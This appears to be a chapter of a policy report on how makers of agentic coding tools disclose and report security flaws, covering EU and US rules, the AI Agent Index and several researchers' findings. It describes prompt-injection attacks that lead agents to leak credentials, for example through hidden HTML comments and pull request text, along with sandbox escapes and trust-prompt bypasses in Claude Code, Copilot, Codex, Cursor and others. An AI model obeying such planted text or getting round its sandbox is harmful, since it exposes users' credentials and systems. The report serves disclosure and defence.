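The law firm Orrick confirmed in September 2026 that most duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act still start on 11 December 2027 (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026. The European Commission has delayed some of the technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the last of the general standards are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before most duties start.

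A product already on the market by December 2027 has to meet the Act's security requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. In the Commission's example, an update that fixes crashing apps on a smart TV does not bring the TV under the Act, but an update that lets it control other devices in the home does.

Agentic developer tools may not keep this exemption for long because they change so often. An update that lets a coding agent operate a browser would probably count as a substantial modification. A new default could also count if it raises the risk in a way the maker had not assessed. If Anthropic had switched Claude Code to auto mode in 2028, it might have argued that the change lowered the risk, and its August 2026 experiment would have been useful evidence.

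### What manufacturers must now report

The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before it began (Jones Day, 2026). Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product or threaten its ability to protect important data.

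A researcher's demonstration is not evidence of a malicious attack, so Mindgard's and Cato's demonstrations of flaws in Antigravity and Cursor would not by themselves have triggered the duty. Mindgard's seven-month wait for an answer from Cursor is more relevant to a rule starting in 2027 that requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay".

Prompt injection also makes the reporting duty uncertain. If a criminal's web page leads an agent to steal a customer's data, the vendor may have to report an exploited vulnerability even though no one knows how to remove the underlying weakness. It is unclear whether the vendor would have to report each new attack technique or could treat them all as one known flaw. Article 4(3) also doesn't mention the reporting duty, so a company with an unfinished preview would be wise to report attacks on it.

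These reports could provide evidence that vendors have rarely published, such as how often real attacks succeed. The public will see little of this evidence directly. ENISA must submit a report on trends to a group of EU governments every two years, with the first due by September 2028.

### Amazon Q Developer in July 2025

In July 2025, an intruder planted a malicious prompt in Amazon's Q coding assistant, and a version of its VS Code extension was released with the prompt in it. The prompt targeted files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the inserted code had stopped the instructions from working. Critics said Amazon's public advisory came late.

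The reporting duty did not apply then. If it had, Amazon would almost certainly have had to report a severe incident, even if no user lost a file. The definition covers any incident that "has led or is capable of leading to" the introduction of malicious code into a product, so it doesn't matter whether the code ran successfully. The Act doesn't define malicious code, and a lawyer might dispute whether plain-English instructions qualify. But the attacker had also inserted program code to pass the instructions to the assistant, and the incident threatened important data in any case.

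| Deadline | What Amazon would have had to send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, including whether it suspected a malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment, the measures it had taken and what users could do |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A detailed report on the severity, impact, likely cause and remedies |

The time limit would have started when Amazon became aware of the incident, so the duty would not have shortened the time during which Amazon's own checks missed the altered version.

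It would also have only partly answered the critics, because the 24-hour warning goes to authorities, not the public. Amazon would have had to inform affected users too, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for that. If a manufacturer doesn't tell users in good time, the national response team may do so. The team may also inform the public, or order the manufacturer to, when this is necessary to deal with the incident or otherwise in the public interest. Amazon could still have published its advisory several days later, but authorities would already have known about the incident and could have pressed for an earlier warning.

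### The US request to delay GPT-5.6

The United States had no such general federal duty in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

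Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said it preferred not to release models this way. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners. OpenAI confirmed that the government had to clear customers before they got access (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

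Government specialists tested GPT-5.6 at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after it confirmed the limited release. It launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on the model, the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

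A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official was right about the law, since the June order bars compulsory licensing of AI models, but in practice the government decided which customers could use the model during the limited release.

OpenAI also had reason to think that refusing might hurt its business. That same month, the Commerce Department had issued a binding order barring foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to take them off the market. The Information described staggered releases as a "new normal" after the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

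OpenAI pointed out that the government hadn't yet finalised the standards for such releases. This seriously weakened the request as a release gate, because outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the government's tests or OpenAI's changes. The delay may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but it set no clear precedent for the next model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead,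 project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
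| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company-wide standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

These commitments remain voluntary. A company can meet the second by hiring an auditor who has not started work, because the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the five makes a release depend on an auditor's findings, so a signatory could launch a new agent in January before its auditor had examined anything. The dates still make the promises easier to check than they were in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

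The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The EU's reporting duty, by contrast, is already law and has deadlines measured in hours.

### Tools built on another company's model

Two other sets of rules, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), are binding but apply to AI model developers. A company that builds a coding tool on another firm's model may fall outside both, even if its tool can run commands on a customer's computer.

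The White House accord has a similar gap, because Microsoft, Amazon and Cursor's maker all offer agentic developer tools but are not among its six signatories. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover their installed products no matter who supplies the model, and it requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over components from other companies. If a code editor gives a hijacked model access to every file on the computer, the editor's maker could not blame the model's developer for the weak sandbox.

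## How outsiders judge the disclosures

The Cyber Resilience Act will let authorities request a vendor's technical file, but the public will still depend on what vendors choose to publish. Outsiders can check whether a disclosure is complete by listing what users ought to know and looking for each item. They can also attack the product to see whether it behaves as the vendor says. A vendor can pass either check and fail the other, because the thoroughness of its documentation need not match the quality of its product.

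### What the AI Agent Index counted

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed check of how complete developers' disclosures are. It records what developers had made public about 30 AI agents by 31 December 2025.

The team started with 95 candidate agents suggested by AI research tools. An agent qualified only if it could work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, act on outside systems and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to matter in practice, which meant that it had attracted public interest, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The public also had to be able to use it for general tasks without software engineering skills.

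Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop. A second person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public information and sometimes tried a product's interface, but they did not test how any agent behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

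Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across 30 agents, or 56%. They found none for 92 of the other 1,110 fields, or about 8%, so developers evidently know how to document a product but publish much less about its safety.

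| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents, including Claude Code | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Most other developers published safety information only about the underlying model, if at all. Readers cannot tell from a model's card whether the agent's sandbox works or what its tools let it do. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only the same four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

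The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight safety fields filled, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had one filled.

### What a filled field leaves out

The Index excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but includes Claude Code because people can also use it for general tasks. It also excludes limited pre-releases, the stage at which a vendor decides whether to give more people access, so Claude in Chrome would not have qualified during its 1,000-user pilot.

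Because the Index is a snapshot, it also can't show whether a vendor published a document before release or after researchers found a flaw. Google's list of known issues for Antigravity would look equally complete either way.

A company that leaves a field blank may have tested its product and kept the results private. A more complete entry doesn't mean a safer agent, since one of the eight fields records known incidents and a reported security problem fills it. Claude Code is one of eight agents with a recorded incident. Companies can also disclose a test without giving useful detail. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

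The exact counts are also somewhat uncertain. The university's summary reports 198 empty fields across the whole Index and five agents with known incidents, while the paper reports 227 and eight. The difference doesn't change the main result, because it would take dozens of errors, nearly all in the same direction, to make the safety fields look as well documented as the rest.

### Comment and Control

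In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published research that tested several vendors' claims. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes one type of prompt injection that worked against three tools: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for flaws; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped confirm the attack.

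All three agents read text that strangers can write, such as a bug report or a pull request title, and run in an environment that contains credentials. Guan showed that hostile text could make each agent reveal some of those credentials on GitHub itself. The Anthropic and Google tools could start automatically when a stranger submitted something, but Copilot started only after a trusted person assigned it the task.

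Not every project that used these tools was exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds credentials when someone proposes a change from their own copy of a project, though some projects override this protection.

The three vendors had published very different things beforehand.

| Tool | What the vendor had published | Response to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A warning, in place by November 2025, to use it only on trusted pull requests | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, updated the documentation and paid $100 |
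| Gemini CLI Action | Guan and SecurityWeek mention no earlier warning | Added protective instructions for the model and paid $1,337 |
| Copilot coding agent | Statements that GitHub filters hidden text and restricts network access | Closed the report as a known issue, later reopened it and paid $500 |

Anthropic launched its review tool in August 2025. Its *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* promoted automatic reviews of every new pull request and did not mention prompt injection, but the tool's README file, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, states that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.

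Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic updated this part of its documentation in November 2025, after Guan privately reported the flaw in October. Users therefore had a clear warning about five months before Guan published the attack, but it came about three months after launch.

The warning also greatly limits what the product is good for. Maintainers have the most reason to want a security review when code comes from a stranger, but that is when Anthropic tells them to look at the pull request themselves first. Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that makes outside contributors wait for a maintainer's approval, but users have to turn it on separately. Someone who copies the sample configuration from the top of the README and stops reading could easily miss it.

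GitHub's promises were more specific, so they were easier to test. By June 2025, GitHub stated in its documentation that Copilot filters out characters that users can't see. In its November threat model, GitHub added that its attempts to remove hidden text ensure that Copilot receives only what maintainers can clearly see, but an attempt can't ensure that. GitHub's *Risks and mitigations*, in a version from April 2026, states that Copilot does not receive HTML comments, for example, which are notes in the text that GitHub does not display.

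Guan got instructions to Copilot by hiding them in an HTML comment. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, had reported that GitHub removed HTML comments before Copilot received the text. Both results could be correct if GitHub changed the product between the tests, or if the text reached Copilot by a route that the filter didn't cover. GitHub at first told Guan that it could not reproduce the flaw. Without knowing which versions each side tested, outsiders can't tell whether the filter had stopped working or had always had a gap.

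To prevent credential theft, GitHub also kept some credentials away from the commands Copilot ran, scanned new code for credentials, and limited network access with a firewall. Guan got past all three protections. The firewall has to let Copilot reach GitHub, so the credentials left through a permitted connection, as the documents had in the Cowork leak.

One protection GitHub had promised may have worked, however. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* states that Copilot can't read a project's ordinary build credentials, and the four credentials Guan extracted were ones that a part of the agent was already using.

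GitHub called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation". If GitHub already knew about the limitation, it should have included it in its threat model, because customers could have used that information to decide which projects to open to Copilot.

Google also had reason to expect an attack of this kind. CyberScoop reported that the security company Aikido had told Google about a similar flaw in Gemini CLI, which Google fixed. Aikido warned that the flaw came from how most AI models work and was not limited to Gemini.

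### Fixes without a public notice

Guan doubted that the fixes dealt with the cause. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said that Google had changed the model's instructions but not the tools it could use, and that Anthropic had blocked one command instead of allowing only the few commands a review needs. His criticism of the design is reasonable, but he had not tried a full attack on Anthropic's tool after the fix.

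None of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. Organisations use these notices to find out which of their software needs updating. A revised README reaches only people who go back and read it. Guan told Lyons that some users had locked their set-up to a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable".

It is less obvious that Copilot needed an advisory, because GitHub runs it on its own servers and can update it for everyone. An advisory could still have told customers to check whether someone had already attacked them. Guan recommends looking for hidden comments in bug reports that people have assigned to Copilot.

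### Flaws in several vendors' sandboxes

Guan's attack relied on what agents read, but in July researchers at Pillar Security concentrated on what agents write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. This resembles the delayed attack that Liu and colleagues described, except that the developer's own software may run the hostile code without the developer doing anything.

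The vendors responded differently:

- **Cursor** was affected by four of the seven flaws, and Cohen and colleagues list all four as fixed.
- **OpenAI** was affected by two, also listed as fixed. It paid a bounty for one that it rated as high severity.
- **Google** shared one of the fixed flaws through Gemini CLI. It accepted two others in Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating because it considered them difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either.

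The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google downgraded its two Antigravity flaws "and moved on". Google had some reason for the lower rating, since an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a malicious project. But one of the flaws bypassed Secure Mode, in which Google had fixed a different flaw in February. People who turn on Secure Mode probably do so because they don't fully trust what the agent will read.

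Other researchers found more shared flaws that month. Hyrax (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested six tools, including Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, and found that a malicious project could make them change a file outside the project folder. In several cases, this happened before the user saw a request for approval. Another company, Cymulate, found that Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot's command-line version had the same type of flaw that Cursor and Mindgard had argued about.

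One likely reason for these similarities is that the vendors built on the same older software. Git and VS Code have long let a project's settings start other programs, which was less dangerous when people wrote and reviewed those settings themselves. BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* describes a six-month investigation by Ari Marzouk that supports this explanation. He found more than 30 flaws in over ten products, and every product he tested could be attacked through features of its underlying editor.

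A vendor's disclosure can be accurate and still mislead users. For example, a vendor may correctly state that its agent can write only inside the project folder, even though other programs on the computer run the files the agent puts there. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking vendors what the agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox trust those files, and which commands need no approval.

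### Default settings and the trust prompt

In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub projects, which avoided a possible objection from vendors that researchers attack unusual configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole credentials from those projects while the tools ran in their default configurations. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported that Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned a CVE, which it had not done for the flaw Guan reported.

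The same month, Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens after a user agrees to trust a project in Codex or Claude Code. In both tools, the project could run its own code before the user typed a request. Codex asks for a second approval before it runs one kind of automatic command, but the researchers found another project setting that started a program without that approval.

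This is partly by design, because the user has said the project is trustworthy. Both vendors advise people to open only projects they trust. Datadog's researchers doubt that anyone can reliably judge whether a project is safe by looking through its files, and recommend treating the decision to trust it as permission to run its code. Stating this in the trust prompt would give people a much better idea of what they were agreeing to.

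### GitSpawn and the September responses

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven coding agents. grith, which makes a security product for such agents, reports that all eight used the same basic method, in which a setting hidden in a project's Git data could make the agent start an attacker's program. Hyrax listed the state of each product at publication.

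| Agent | Status and response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | One flaw fixed, another still open in version 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Fixed |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Goose | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba had accepted the report but not fixed the flaw |
| Grok Build | Not fixed, and an earlier report had been closed without action |
| Hermes Agent | Not fixed, after six attempts to contact the vendor |

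The remaining Claude Code flaw let the attacker's program run before the user saw the trust prompt. Anthropic had already fixed three flaws with the same consequence, but evidently had not found every way a project could run code before the user agreed to trust it.

Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated findings other researchers had already submitted, in one case on the same day. When several people find the same flaw independently, attackers can probably find it too, so a vendor gains little by keeping the flaw secret until it has a fix.

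Accounts of the responses also conflict. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reported that Codex was still vulnerable when Manifold published, but Hyrax listed it as patched. Hyrax gave no version number for Codex, so users couldn't settle the question by checking their installed version. Vendors can cause similar confusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reported that Cursor fixed another Manifold finding in July without an advisory or a changelog entry.

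Many of these researchers work for companies that sell security products for AI agents, which gives them a reason to make flaws sound alarming. The patches are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. But the number of published flaws is a poor way to rank the vendors, because researchers spend more time on popular products and rarely publish failed attacks.

### Six questions that make a disclosure testable

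Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude models in auto mode, including Sonnet 5, all failed. But AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 5 and on Codex with its automatic reviewer. The institute hid instructions in a library's source code and had the agent check the library for security flaws.

The two results don't contradict each other. The institute may have used an attack unlike any that Trajectory Labs tried. One working attack also doesn't show how often it would succeed. Readers can make sense of such results only if the people who publish them answer six questions:

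1. **Which version?** A filter can work in one version and fail in a later one, as Copilot's may have done.
2. **Which attacks?** Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.
3. **How many attempts?** The answer should also state what counts as an attempt. Claude in Chrome's published rates used several different denominators.
4. **Which settings?** Results from a strict mode don't apply to people who use the default.
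5. **Who tested it?** Outside testers add more if they choose their own attacks and can publish the results.
6. **What is excluded?** Users need to know which attacks they have to handle themselves.

Anthropic's warning about its security review tool is short enough to check against all six.

| Question | Anthropic's answer in the README |
|---|---|
| Which version? | No version or date, though the sample configuration fetches the current code |
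| Which attacks? | Prompt injection in general |
| How many attempts? | No test results |
| Which settings? | Approval required for all outside contributors |
| Who tested it? | No tester named |
| What is excluded? | Pull requests that the maintainer doesn't trust |

The README is clear about settings and exclusions, probably the most useful information for a maintainer. Someone who runs a public project can use it to decide not to let the tool review strangers' code automatically. Anthropic doesn't claim that the tool resists attacks, so it doesn't need an attack success rate to support the warning.

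Researchers can't do much to test the statement that a tool is "not hardened", because both successful and failed attacks are consistent with it. Anthropic could add a claim that outsiders can check, such as a list of the commands the tool may run from a named version onwards. If someone then got the tool to run a command that wasn't on the list, everyone could agree that Anthropic had a flaw to fix.

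The questions also don't cover whether a warning explains what an attacker could gain, which is important in this case. Anthropic warns about prompt injection in the README but doesn't explain this. A maintainer might assume that the worst outcome is a bad review and accept that risk for a small project. Guan showed that the tool could expose the project's credentials, and a maintainer who knew that might well decide differently.
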